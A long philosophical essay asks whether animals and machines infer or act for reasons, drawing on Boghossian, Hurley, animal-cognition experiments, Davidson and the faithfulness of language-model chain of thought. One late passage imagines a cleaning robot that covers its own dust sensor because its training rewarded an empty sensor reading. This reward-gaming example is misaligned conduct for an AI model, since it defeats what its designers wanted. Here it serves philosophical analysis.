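Matthew Boyle answers that reason makes a creature's whole mind different in kind. In "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016) he criticizes the idea that human beings have the same sort of perceptions and desires as other animals, with a power of reflection added. He argues that this would make it hard to explain how reflection and desire work together or why they belong to a single subject. A person's desires would simply arise in her, and her reason could only manage them from outside, as a rider manages a horse. Boyle thinks that a rational creature's desires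 are already the kind of thing she can have reasons for. The woman with the umbrella does not need to reflect, because her wish to stay dry is open to the question "Why?" from the start.

Boyle's view explains unreflective human action better than a bare ability to step back does, but it also means that behavioural experiments have little bearing on whether an animal reasons. If a rat and a person both stop working for a food that has made them ill, Boyle can accept that they behave alike and still hold that they want the food in different senses. Children also pose a problem for the view, since they seem to acquire the ability to reflect gradually, and it is hard to say when a child's wanting would change in kind.

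### Acting reasonably and acting because it is reasonable

Butterfill distinguishes purposive acts that happen because they are in fact reasonable from those that happen because the agent takes them to be reasonable. A woman who sees the last bus about to leave might start running. She may be running to reach the bus before it goes, or to get the driver to notice her and wait. Quite possibly she has no view about which, because she cares only about catching the bus. Butterfill calls this kind of action "information-based but unreflective".

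The same act can change from one kind to the other. Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him, without knowing why a kiss should console anyone. Then she works out why and keeps kissing him. She still means to console him, but she now acts partly because she finds what she is doing reasonable.

Butterfill uses a dispute about what makes something a person's reason to make the distinction precise. Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given flowers of any kind. Either fact would justify buying them, so the question is what determines which one was Ashwin's reason. Philosophers Butterfill calls Mentalists say that Ashwin's state of mind determines it. Those he calls Teleologists say that it depends on what the act relies on when it works in the normal way. Ruth Millikan, for instance, would ask why such purchases succeeded in the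 past. If they cheered people up because those people liked lilies, then Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason, whatever he thinks about reasons.

Butterfill argues that each side is right about one kind of action. Rats that press a lever for sugar fit the Teleologists' account. Citing experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, he argues that the rats press for a purpose, but he doubts that rats can think about reasons as reasons. For the other kind, he returns to Tom, who now overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, even though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom acts for a purpose but is irrational by his own standards. The Teleologist's account doesn't allow for such irrationality, because on that account a reason is a condition under which the act works, so an agent's reasons always favour what he does.

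Tom's case suggests looking at whether other agents can act against their own judgment. A rat can fail to get its sugar, but it is much harder to show that it pressed the lever against its own judgment about how to get sugar. If a chess program rated a move as losing and played it anyway, its programmers would look for a bug rather than suppose that it had acted against its better judgment.

### Where these arguments leave animals and machines

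Each argument excludes most animals for a different reason, so each sets a different requirement for a machine. The table includes a proposal by Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, that a robot with beliefs and goals cannot reason unless it can also ask itself how propositions are related.

| Philosopher | What most animals lack | What a machine would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boghossian | Control over what they conclude | Enough control for people to hold it responsible for reasoning badly |
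| Pettit | Beliefs about how propositions are related | To ask whether its beliefs are consistent, and to let the answer guide it |
| Korsgaard | Any distance from their own motives | To treat a goal as something that it might reject |
| Boyle | Beliefs and desires of the rational kind | A rational mind throughout, not a checking routine added to a simpler system |
| Butterfill | Awareness of reasons as reasons | To do some things because it finds them reasonable |

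The requirement about control comes from a later paper, *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018), which surveys everything people call inference, from written proofs to the workings of the eye. Boghossian is interested in the sense that matters to the theory of knowledge, in which a person makes one belief her basis for another, the basis can be good or bad, and others can hold her responsible for it. He excludes machines because people blame their designers, builders or users instead, and animals because it is hard to see how they could have concluded otherwise.

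Hilary Kornblith had argued for including animals, citing the piping plover. When a predator approaches its nest, the bird lures it away by pretending to have a broken wing. If the bird learns that a particular visitor is harmless, it stops performing for that visitor. Kornblith calls this reasoning, since the bird combines what it sees with what it remembers, and does so because of what these states represent. Boghossian replies that the depressed man's thoughts also follow one another because of what they represent. He allows that such transitions may explain what animals and machines do, but he doesn't count them as inference in his sense.

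The reply shows that Kornblith's definition is too loose, but not that the plover is like the depressed man. His second thought would come whether or not the first was any evidence for it, whereas the plover changes its behaviour according to its evidence about the visitor.

Boghossian's grounds for excluding animals and machines are thin. He excludes machines because of whom people blame, which could change without any change in the machines. He includes children because adults say things to them like "you mustn't jump to conclusions". He guesses that children grasp the idea of one thing following from another at around three or four, when they learn to tell appearance from reality, but admits that he doesn't know the research. If a guess is enough to include four-year-olds, excluding chimpanzees requires a stronger reason than the difficulty of seeing how they could have concluded otherwise.

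### What the Tortoise said

Even for human beings, it is hard to say what taking is. The obvious answer is that it is a further belief, to the effect that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll had shown the trouble with this in 1895, in a short dialogue called "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". Carroll's example comes from Euclid, but the rain will do as well:

1. There was rain in the night.
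2. If there was rain in the night, the streets are wet.
3. So the streets are wet.

The Tortoise accepts (1) and (2) but not (3), and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles says that (3) follows. The Tortoise asks him to write that down as something else to be accepted:

- (A) If (1) and (2) are true, (3) is true.

The Tortoise readily accepts (A), but he still does not accept (3). He now has three premises, and nobody has yet asked him to accept that *these three* lead to the conclusion. So Achilles adds another line:

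- (B) If (1), (2) and (A) are true, (3) is true.

The Tortoise accepts (B) as well, and so it goes on. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles is still writing.

Now suppose that taking is a belief like (A). To use (A), the thinker must make another inference, from (1), (2) and (A) to (3). By the taking condition, that inference requires another taking, (B), and so on, so she never reaches the conclusion. The same regress can arise with an action. A woman in a cold room wants to be warmer and knows that closing the window would help. If she must also judge that this is a reason to close it, and then infer from that judgment that she should get up, she will never get up.

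Korsgaard's reflective agent faces a related danger, because she can step back from her endorsement of a motive just as she stepped back from the motive. Korsgaard answers that reflection ends with a person's conception of who she is, for instance as a mother or a citizen, and finally as a human being. This shows where justification ends, but it doesn't explain how an endorsement leads to an act without another inference.

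Boghossian considers whether (A) could be a background belief rather than a premise, and finds this circular. A thinker bases her conclusion on her premises but not on her background beliefs, so the distinction relies on the notion of basing, which an account of inference was supposed to explain.

### Intuition, rule or disposition

Taking, then, may be an appearance rather than a belief. It may just strike someone that the conclusion follows, in the way that there seem to be more whole numbers than even numbers, even to people who know better. Nobody infers an appearance like this, so it can start an inference without an earlier inference.

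In 2012 Boghossian rejected this proposal. He could not see how an intuition that (A) is true would justify a thinker in moving to (3), unless she could already infer. By 2018 he accepted that intuitions could explain how people get into the state of taking. He explained how they get from that state to the conclusion by comparing the thinker to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. He says this general intention controls the player's strokes, and the player draws no inferences during the rally.

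An argument in Boghossian's earlier paper suggests that the tennis player does have to infer. Someone who follows the rule "Answer every email at once" has to notice that an email has arrived and conclude that he must answer it now, and Boghossian insisted that this is an inference however quickly it happens. The tennis player also applies a general instruction to a particular ball. If he can do that without inferring, it is hard to see why the person answering email can't.

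Boghossian brought in the email because in 2012 he favoured the view that to infer is to follow a rule. This would explain why inference is so general. Someone who has no idea what a Malament-Hogarth space-time is can still conclude that it has no Cauchy surface if she is told that nothing of that type has one. But if inferring is following a rule, and following a rule requires inferring what the rule demands, nobody could ever start inferring. Boghossian responded by treating rule-following as basic and giving up on analysing it. He conceded that reasoning might then be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is. Treating rule-following as basic also leaves no way to tell whether a rat or a program is following a rule or merely behaving in accordance with one.

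A simpler proposal is that taking (1) and (2) to support (3) is a disposition to accept the corresponding conclusion when one accepts thoughts of that form. This avoids the regress because the thinker has no extra thought to put to use. Boghossian objects that a rule covers infinitely many cases while a person's dispositions are finite. He also thinks that following the rule should explain why a person has the disposition, which it can't do if following the rule is the same thing as having the disposition. And the depressed man is also disposed to move from one thought to another, though he isn't drawing an inference.

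Boghossian considers a more specific disposition, which Tim Scanlon suggested to him in conversation. On this proposal, a thinker infers when her premises cause her conclusion and she would offer them as her reasons if asked. Boghossian answers that what she would say is good evidence of her reasons, but that it cannot make the premises her reasons or give them their effect on what she thought.

### Whether a disposition lets machines back in

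If a simple disposition is enough for inference, almost everything again counts as drawing inferences. Even a pocket calculator is disposed to show 4 when someone enters 2 + 2. To exclude the calculator and the depressed man, an account must require a disposition that responds to whether the premises actually support the conclusion.

One candidate is a disposition to correct oneself. Suppose a man reasons that the street is wet, that rain would make it wet, and that it has therefore rained. A friend points out that a street sweeper would also make it wet. The man withdraws his conclusion and becomes more careful about arguments of the same form on other subjects. The depressed man, told that his having fun is no evidence of suffering, would probably agree and go on having the thought. Describing this difference in their behavior does not require attributing to either man a further belief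 about premises and conclusions.

The model-based agent at the lever meets only part of this standard. It corrects a *premise* when it sees the blocked tube, but it always multiplies probability by worth and cannot discover that this is the wrong way to combine them. A program that could detect and repair faults in how it draws conclusions would come closer, and nothing in the standard rules out a machine that does this.

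Boghossian would not count the working of an automatic mechanism inside a person as reasoning, however good the mechanism was at correcting itself. He holds that reasoning must be the person's own doing all the way to the conclusion, and that she must at least be able to become aware of why she is drawing it. Some philosophers therefore add that the thinker must be disposed to *endorse* the step, which would again exclude rats.

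Others reject the taking condition itself. Crispin Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that automatic mechanisms cannot satisfy it and concludes that philosophers should drop it. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition cannot plausibly account for everything people know by inference, and that philosophers can understand inference without it. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes instead to test theories of inference by whether they explain why it is absurd to say "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the one is no reason to believe the other". Boghossian answers that the taking condition explains this. Nicholas Shea also looks for what the depressed man's thoughts lack, and suggests that feelings of reliability and unreliability are part of how reflective thinkers reason responsibly. Susan Hurley and Cameron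 Buckner defend animals more directly by arguing that a creature can have reasons without reflecting on them.

The disposition to correct oneself seems the most promising of these proposals. It distinguishes the man with the wet street from the depressed man, as the taking condition was meant to, and avoids Carroll's regress. But this disposition comes in degrees, and requiring it no longer supports the claim that only a self-conscious thinker can infer.

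### Reasoning models and reasons for action

The question has recently become relevant to engineers because developers now describe some language models as "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), notes that most research on whether a chain of thought is faithful to the computation behind the answer looks at patterns of input and output. Philosophers, by contrast, have asked whether the thinker construes the evidence in a certain way and draws the conclusion *because* of that construal. The talk grants that the philosophical tradition risks making inference too intellectual, but argues that engineers have practical reasons to consider its richer notion of inference when they design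 agents that can better judge the reliability of their own beliefs.

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model will usually offer premises. On Scanlon's proposal, offering them would help to make the answer an inference, provided that the premises also caused the answer. Experiments can test whether they did by interfering with the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes.

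Wang (2025) makes a much stronger claim in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, that no AI agent or algorithm of any kind responds to practical reasons. Wang imagines a choice between arriving a little earlier, with a 0.5 chance of killing a pedestrian, and arriving a little later with everyone safe. A human driver chooses the later arrival for a reason. A well-designed driving program also chooses it every time, but Wang denies that the program is responding to a reason. Wang argues first that responding to reasons does not reduce to a pattern of behaviour that engineers could train or code, and second that it requires intentionality, the capacity to have states that are *about* things, which Wang says no known AI has.

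Wang makes the claim in an appendix, as a premise in an argument against the philosopher Ruth Chang, and supports it mainly by citing other work. The first ground shows at most that good behaviour is not enough, and leaves open whether a given machine has whatever else the driver has. Teleologists would dispute the second ground. Millikan, for example, defines what a belief is about by the conditions under which the acts it causes succeed. On such a theory, a program whose internal states help it avoid pedestrians might well have states about pedestrians.

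Wang's main argument is closer to Korsgaard's view. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Neither option seemed better to him, but they were not equally good either, since a slightly better chance of being useful in the war would not have settled the matter. Wang argues that people can resolve such a choice by deliberating until their priorities change, whereas current AI agents can only pick arbitrarily, because they cannot revise their own objectives as people do. Wang accepts this last point as fact, based on expert opinion, but notes that some systems already adjust their own reward functions within limits, under learning rules that people designed to serve human purposes.

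Korsgaard's test does not obviously require more than that. People do not design the way their brains learn, yet they can still ask whether an aim is worth having. Wang answers that people do not usually revise their aims to serve someone else's purposes, but some do. An employee whose firm trained her to care more about safety has changed her priorities, and she can now decline a shortcut because she cares about safety. If a machine cannot do the same, the reason must be how it revises its objectives, not whose purposes the revision serves.

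## The view that representing value and consequence separately is enough

In Korsgaard's view, a crow that wants food and learns to open a latch has intelligence but not reason. Some psychologists and philosophers think the crow may already have everything that acting for a reason requires. On their view, an agent acts for a reason if it represents what an act would produce, separately represents what that outcome is worth, and acts by flexibly combining the two. It doesn't also have to take its premises to support a conclusion.

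### Two criteria

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a standard of this kind for animals. The animal's behaviour must depend on both a belief that the act has a certain effect and a desire for that effect. The belief corresponds to the consequence premise and the desire to the value premise. They restated the standard in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995) as a demand for "rational interaction" between the belief and the desire.

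The belief criterion excludes behaviour that only looks as if the animal knows what effect its action will have. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl moved away from chicks that walked towards it and came closer to chicks that walked away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. They presumably wanted the food, but a chick that knew how its walking affected the bowl would have walked away from it.

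Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still reached the food about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that chasing works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a single pigeon. It had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. The signal no longer came before food, so the pecking died out. But once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief, but it made the pigeon start pecking again.

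The desire criterion excludes the opposite case, an animal that knows what its act produces but would keep producing it whatever it was worth. A behavior can show one kind of sensitivity without the other. Rats stop approaching the place where food arrives as soon as the food has been paired with nausea, but they keep approaching it when doing so makes them lose the food. They adjust their lever pressing when it stops producing food, but after the food has been paired with nausea, they adjust it only once they have tasted the food again. Neuroscientists now commonly use both criteria to define goal-directed action, as *Hierarchical Action Control* explains. An animal could also meet each criterion separately and still fail to combine the two, which *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* identifies as a third type of failure.

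Heyes and Dickinson wanted a standard that an animal could fail. People readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and can do so even for a sunflower turning to the light. Evolution has fitted most animals to their surroundings, so their behaviour there looks sensible whatever produces it. Experimenters therefore have to create odd situations, like the retreating bowl, in which an animal that understood its act would behave differently from one that didn't. A failure can still mislead them, because they may have changed something other than what the animal believes or wants.

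Some theories of the brain call into question whether value and consequence are represented separately. They explain both perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between what an animal expects and what happens. On this account, a thirsty animal drinks because it "expects" not to be thirsty. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that this principle leaves important parts of behaviour unexplained. They distinguish states that represent what is probable from states that represent what is valuable. An animal can need both, for example when it expects a drought but wants rain.

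### Reasons bound to one context

The philosopher Susan Hurley asked how widely an animal must be able to apply a reason for that reason to be the animal's own. A person who knows that Ann is taller than Bill, and Bill taller than Carl, can conclude that Ann is taller than Carl, and can reason in the same way about prices or the ages of trees. Some philosophers hold that having a reason requires this general ability to take a thought apart and reuse its parts on any subject. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley is willing to grant this for reasons to believe something but denies it for reasons to act.

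Hurley describes a possible case in which a monkey has seen that A dominates B and that B dominates C, but has never seen A and C together. The monkey registers that A dominates C and uses this for purposes such as deciding whom to avoid and whom to befriend. But she cannot use the same sort of comparisons to work out which of three trees has the most fruit. Natural selection might have produced the ability for social life, where it was most useful, without making it general. Within social life, she can still pursue one end by different means and use one means for different ends. Hurley calls such areas of competence "islands of practical rationality".

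People, too, can solve a problem about one subject and fail at a problem of the same form about another. Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which ones they had to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. More than nine in ten choose D alone, or D and 3. But Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do well when a rule of the same form says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, so that checking it means looking for cheats. If someone catches a cheat this way, it would be strange to deny that she acted for a reason just because she would have failed with the letters and numbers.

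Hurley thinks an animal that can act for a reason must be able to generalize it beyond a single occasion, but she claims it need not generalize far. This makes the third view less demanding than it may first appear. It requires two representations that recombine, but they need not recombine with everything else the animal knows.

### Choosing fewer sweets to get more

Hurley's main example comes from Sarah Boysen's work with chimpanzees. In *Responses to quantity*, Boysen and Berntson (1995) tested two chimpanzees that had learned to use Arabic numerals. One chose between two dishes of sweets. The other received the chosen dish, and the chooser got the remaining one. To get four sweets instead of two, the chooser had to point at the dish with two.

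Both animals kept pointing at the larger amount. Chimpanzees made the same mistake when the experimenter simply took the chosen sweets away, and were still making it after 400 trials, so the presence of a rival was not the cause. But when the experimenters put numerals in the dishes, the choosing chimpanzee immediately began picking the smaller numeral. In a further study, Boysen, Berntson and Hannan found the same immediate change in every animal they tested. One of Boysen's chimpanzees, Sheba, went back to choosing the larger amount as soon as real sweets replaced the numerals.

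Hurley suggests that the numerals gave Sheba a reason she did not have when she was looking at sweets. Pointing at sweets may be like the behavior of a rat that keeps approaching food even when approaching makes it lose the food. Pointing at a numeral is the same bodily movement, but Sheba adjusted her pointing to what she would get by it. If Hurley is right, the two criteria apply to an act in a context, and it makes little sense to ask whether Sheba's pointing meets them in general.

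Boysen's explanation is that the sight of the sweets interfered with Sheba's choice. Sheba may have known that pointing at the smaller amount would get her more, but been unable to stop herself from pointing at the larger one. Most researchers who use the task treat it as a test of inhibition, the ability to hold back a strong response. Young children have similar trouble. In a game devised by James Russell, a child can see which of two boxes holds a chocolate, and the experimenter gets whichever box the child points to. Children under three kept pointing to the chocolate. Three-year-olds did better with a mechanical pointer than with a finger, though not from the first trial.

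To decide between the two explanations, Hurley turns to a later experiment. *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson, 1999) describes trials with a numeral in one dish and real sweets in the other. If sweets have a pull that the animal must resist, that pull should be strongest here, because a numeral has none. Yet overall the chimpanzees chose the smaller quantity about as reliably as they did with two numerals. Three of the five did as well with the mixed pairs as with two numerals. The other two were at chance, one because it always chose the sweets and the other because it always chose the numeral.

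This is weaker evidence for Hurley than she suggests. Boysen and colleagues had predicted the result on the ground that reading a numeral would put the animal in a frame of mind in which sweets distracted it less. Work with other primates also points both ways:

- Two orangutans learned to choose the smaller of two visible piles of grapes, one after 7 sessions and the other after 14, so an ape does not always need symbols to solve the task.
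- Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006), in *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, tested 18 apes of four species with raisins. The apes did better when coloured lids hid the raisins, which fits the idea that visible food distracts them. But they had learned which colour stood for which amount, so the lids were also symbols.
- The same apes did better with one raisin against four than with none against four. A wrong choice in the second case left them with nothing, which should have helped if they were weighing the consequences. To choose correctly, however, they had to point at an empty dish.
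- Tamarins, which are small monkeys, did no better when the experimenter closed her hands over the food. They began to choose the smaller amount when colours stood for the amounts, but only if the wrong colour brought them nothing.

On either explanation, the numeral trials support the view that separate representations are enough. Sheba wanted more sweets, knew which choice would bring them, and made that choice. The explanations differ over the trials with actual sweets. Hurley's implies that Sheba had no reason she could act on for pointing at the smaller pile, while Boysen's implies that she had such a reason and acted against it. If Boysen is right, Sheba is more like Butterfill's Tom than any rat is, since Tom overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger although he knows it won't work.

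Animals of the same species also differ in how far they can extend such a rule. Glady, Genty and Roeder (2012), in *Brown Lemurs Can Master the Qualitative Version of the Reverse-Reward Contingency*, had four lemurs choose between two kinds of food and gave them the kind they did not pick. Two learned to pick the food they liked less and applied the rule to new combinations of foods. Only one of them could also apply it to different amounts of the same food. By Hurley's measure, both lemurs had a reason, but one had a larger island of rationality.

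### Facts and similarities

Hans-Johann Glock reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a reason is. In "Can Animals Act for Reasons?" (2009) he argues, as Dancy does, that reasons are facts about the world, not states of mind. If a dog digs under a tree because a bone is buried there, its reason is that the bone is there, and its belief only enables it to act on that reason. A dog that can perceive this fact and wants the bone can therefore act in the light of it. Someone might argue that the dog would have to think about its own beliefs and desires if those were its reasons. Glock thinks that some animals can deliberate as well.

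Glock's argument removes one obstacle, but responding to facts is too easy a test by itself. A sunflower responds to the fact that the sun is in the east. Glock's dog differs from the sunflower because it wants something and relates the fact to what it wants. Showing that it does this would require something like Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria. The dog may also be wrong about where the bone is. If a neighbour has dug up the bone, the dog still digs in the same way, and we have to explain its digging by what it believes, because the bone is no longer there.

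Neither Glock nor the two criteria explain what it is for the belief and the desire to combine rationally. Cameron Buckner offers an explanation in "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds" (2019). He takes from Davidson the idea that to make a practical inference is, at bottom, to classify an option as a kind worth taking. An animal can do this by noticing how closely the option resembles cases it has learned about. For example, a wolf may pick out one elk from a herd because it limps like elk that were easy to catch. The wolf doesn't follow a rule that it could state, and it doesn't need a further thought that the limp is a reason to chase.

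Buckner requires such a judgment to depend on how the animal represents the option, so that the animal's reasons explain what it does. The features the animal relies on must also be a good guide in its environment, as a limp is to weakness, so that the judgment is justified. He adds that some animals are sensitive to how good the match is and can use this to control their choices, for instance by holding back when they are unsure. The depressed man in Boghossian's example has no such control.

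Buckner's standard is a substantive one for inference below the level of self-conscious taking, and it avoids Carroll's regress because the animal simply notices the resemblance. But it fits awkwardly with the demand for separate premises. "This one looks like a good one to chase" may combine what the chase would bring with what that is worth, much as the lever's stored value of 0.8 did. A wolf that has just eaten should lose interest in the elk but still be able to tell which one is weak. If it does, it has kept value and consequence separate, but Buckner's standard does not obviously require that.

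### Value as feeling and value as a number

The two criteria leave open what it is for an outcome to have value for an agent. Peter Railton argued in 2017 that for humans and other animals, outcomes have value through the affective system, the parts of the brain that deal with emotion and reward. In his view, this system models situations, acts and outcomes, including how good or bad each one is. Deliberation depends on these models, but they can also guide action without it. For example, a hiker on a ridge grows uneasy as clouds gather, and turns back. Her unease is a response to what may happen if she continues, and it would fade if the sky cleared.

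Railton thinks this solves four problems about acting for a reason, which Hochstetter and Wong (2017), in *Affective Control of Action*, set out:

- A reason can cause an act in the wrong way, as the tennis player's nerves do.
- If guiding one's conduct by a reason is itself something one does for a reason, a regress begins.
- People respond to reasons when they haven't deliberated.
- People invent reasons afterwards for acts that had other causes.

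The example of the hiker suggests a possible answer to the second and third. Her unease guides her without being another thing she does for a reason, and it is sensitive to the danger before she has thought about it.

Hochstetter and Wong agree that affect matters but doubt that it can do all this. The hiker also needs her motor system to plan and carry out the movements of turning back. Emotion also doesn't always work by evaluating acts. A frightened animal may freeze, with stiff muscles and a slower heart, while its attention sharpens and it gets ready to respond. They also note that followers of Anscombe would probably reject all four problems, because the problems assume that an action is a movement with the right mental causes. Railton's claim is more plausible as an account of the value premise alone. Feelings can make an outcome matter to an animal, while other processes in its brain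 determine how to achieve it.

Railton has since helped to draw up a list for artificial agents that does not start from feeling. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, describes seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. It gives each agent a profile rather than a rank on one scale, so an agent may be high in one capacity and low in another. The profiles of a sponge larva that swims towards the light and settles on a reef, and of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, are both low. The last column of the table applies the list to the model-free agent at the lever.

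| Capacity | What the system can do | Model-free agent at the lever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | Detect and represent its surroundings, its own state and its possible acts | Yes, in a simple form |
| Goal-directedness | Have goals or a value function, and use its resources to pursue them | Yes, it pursues reward |
| Expectation | Assign expected values to its possible acts | Yes, 0.8 and 0.5 |
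| Decision-making | Select and start an act on that basis | Yes |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Form and carry out sequences of acts over time | No |
| Learning | Notice when outcomes differ from expectations, and revise the expectations | Yes |
| Autonomy | Use its capacities without outside control | Yes, more or less |

The model-free agent has some degree of every capacity except planning, yet it fails Heyes and Dickinson's test because it would keep pressing for worthless sugar. Chai and Railton's "goal-directedness" is much weaker than what psychologists call goal-directed action. Their list is useful for comparing agents, but an agent can score well on most of it without representing any consequence of its actions.

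Chai and Railton deny that chatbots have a unified self, consciousness or affect. They say a chatbot that seems supportive is only simulating supportiveness in a shallow, behavioural way. But they do not conclude that AI systems cannot be agents, and they compare these systems to corporations, which pursue goals and follow or break rules without having a single mind or moral emotions. They treat affect as a feature of more sophisticated agency, along with logical reasoning, memory of past episodes and self-reflection.

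This view is in tension with Railton's earlier claim that the affective system is at the core of acting for a reason. If that claim is true of every agent, an AI system without affect could plan and pursue goals but never act for a reason. If it is true only of animals, something else might play the same role in a machine, most obviously a value function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The two criteria support the second reading, since they test whether behaviour changes when an outcome's value changes, not whether the agent feels anything.

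### Mechanisms and mistakes

The main objection to the third view is that it describes a mechanism and leaves out the difference between correct and incorrect reasoning. Someone who reasons badly has made a mistake. But if an animal is built so that a belief and a desire together produce an act, the objection goes, nothing in that arrangement makes the act correct or incorrect.

Hurley takes the objection seriously and illustrates it with a thermostat. A thermostat switches the heating on or off depending on the room's temperature, so it can be said to use different means to one end. Suppose it keeps the room at 17 degrees. It might be trying for 20 and failing, or succeeding at 17, and its dispositions alone do not determine which.

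Hurley thinks two additions make mistakes possible. One is a more complex inner organization, which lets an animal predict what its movements will bring about, try out alternatives in imagination, and trade one aim against another. The other is a history that gives the animal's abilities a function. Following Millikan, Hurley holds that evolution can create a gap between what a system does and what it is supposed to do. If Sheba points at the larger numeral by mistake, her gesture taken by itself could be a bad way to get sweets or a good way to feed her companion. Her other choices, and the function of chimpanzees' interest in food, make it better to describe the gesture as a bad way to get sweets. Sheba can make this mistake even if she could never apply the rule to anything but numerals, because the function and the alternatives both exist within that narrow domain.

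One objection is that a creature without general concepts isn't following a rule that it could break. If the monkey works out who dominates whom but fails with the fruit trees, she may be correctly following a rule that covers only monkeys, rather than misapplying a general one. Hurley answers that the same doubt arises about people. Saul Kripke, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, showed how hard it is to say what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another that has given the same results so far. Having concepts and language doesn't remove this difficulty. Hurley admits that she has no conclusive argument, but she thinks that whatever solves the problem for people will probably draw on their surroundings and history, which animals also have.

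Her reply works for mistakes about means, but less well for mistakes in reasoning, which were what worried Boghossian. Suppose a lever's tube has become blocked out of sight. An animal that presses the lever has a false premise, but may have combined its premises correctly. To show that it can also combine them badly, one would want to see it draw the wrong conclusion from what it knows and then change how it draws such conclusions. Buckner's animals, which hold back when a match is poor, do part of this. Sheba's persistence with the sweets shows how long an animal can go without correcting itself.

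Hurley's two additions do not exclude machines. A thermostat already has a function, which it gets from its makers, and lacks only the inner complexity. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has asked whether training can give learning systems what they need. But a trained machine could get its function either from what its designers intended or from what its training rewarded. If a robot's designers wanted a clean floor but its training rewarded a dust sensor that detected nothing, covering the sensor would be a mistake by the designers' standard but not by the training's.

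## Whether valuing an end is judging it good

A robot that covers its own dust sensor seems to be pursuing something, but it would be odd to say it thinks covering the sensor is good. On a view that goes back to David Hume, this is no reason to deny that the robot has an end, because people don't have to judge their ends good either. On this view, desire moves people to act, and they use their beliefs to work out how to get what they desire.

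Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason can discover that an act would have a certain effect, but that won't move someone who doesn't care about the effect. He also held that a passion can't be false, because it represents nothing. A man's anger, he wrote, no more refers to something beyond itself than his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. Reason can therefore correct a desire only by correcting a belief on which it depends. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it's delicious will lose the longing once someone convinces him that it isn't. If he still longs for it, he has made no mistake. Hume thought that animals also have passions and learn what causes what, so his account applies unchanged to dogs.

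In 1987 Michael Smith restated the Humean view while allowing that desires have content, as beliefs do. He held that a desire has the same direction of fit as an intention. Someone who wants the window shut and sees that it is open will tend to keep the desire and get up to shut it. Smith argued that acting for a reason involves having a goal, that having a goal is being in a state that the world is supposed to fit, and that such a state is a desire. He does not mention a judgment that the goal is good in this argument.

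However, people do seem to act on such judgments. David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988) opens with a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. One is an old friend of yours and good company. The other is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy, and you vote for him without any enthusiasm. Lewis, who sided with Hume, replied that desires can be warm or cold, and that your cold desire to do what was right outweighed your warm desire for your friend's company. Because a Humean can always give this reply, and a defender of the guise of the good can always find some apparent good behind an act, everyday cases are unlikely to settle the dispute.

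### Davidson's climber

Davidson's 1963 account supports the Humean view by explaining what it means to act *because* of a reason. Suppose a woman who walks to work wants to exercise and to save money, and knows that walking lets her do both. Both are reasons for her to walk, but she may be walking only to save money. Davidson argued that the difference must be causal, so in this case her wish to save money made her walk and her wish for exercise did not.

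Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) does not require people to approve of what they want. A man may have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint, Davidson wrote, without ever believing that it would be worth doing, even at the moment he gives in. But "Intending" (1978) identifies an intention with an unconditional judgment that the act is desirable. Wanting something sweet corresponds to a judgment that eating it would be desirable *in so far as* it is sweet. Someone can make that judgment and still not eat it, because it might be poisoned. Someone who intends to eat it judges, without the qualification, that eating it is desirable. On this later account, the man who intends to drink the paint does judge the act desirable, though he may also think that, all things considered, he would do better not to drink it. Davidson therefore ended up closer to the guise of the good than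 the Humeans who cite his 1963 paper.

Davidson also found a gap in the causal account. In "Freedom to Act" (1973) he imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought horrifies him so much that his hands go weak and he lets go. Like the tennis player whose nerves make him double fault against his boss, he does not let go intentionally, although his desire and belief cause the movement.

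Davidson contrasted the climber with a man who shoots at someone and misses, but whose shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man acted on his desire and belief when he fired, and only the way the shot led to the death was abnormal. In the climber's case, the abnormality comes earlier, in how the desire and belief cause the movement itself. Davidson said that the attitudes must cause the act "in the right way", and he doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

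The climber is a problem for the claim that separate representations of value and consequence are enough, because his slip depends on both. If the other man's weight had not bothered him, or if he had known that the rope was also tied to a rock, the thought would not have unnerved him. An experimenter who varied only what the climber wanted and believed would count the slip as goal-directed action.

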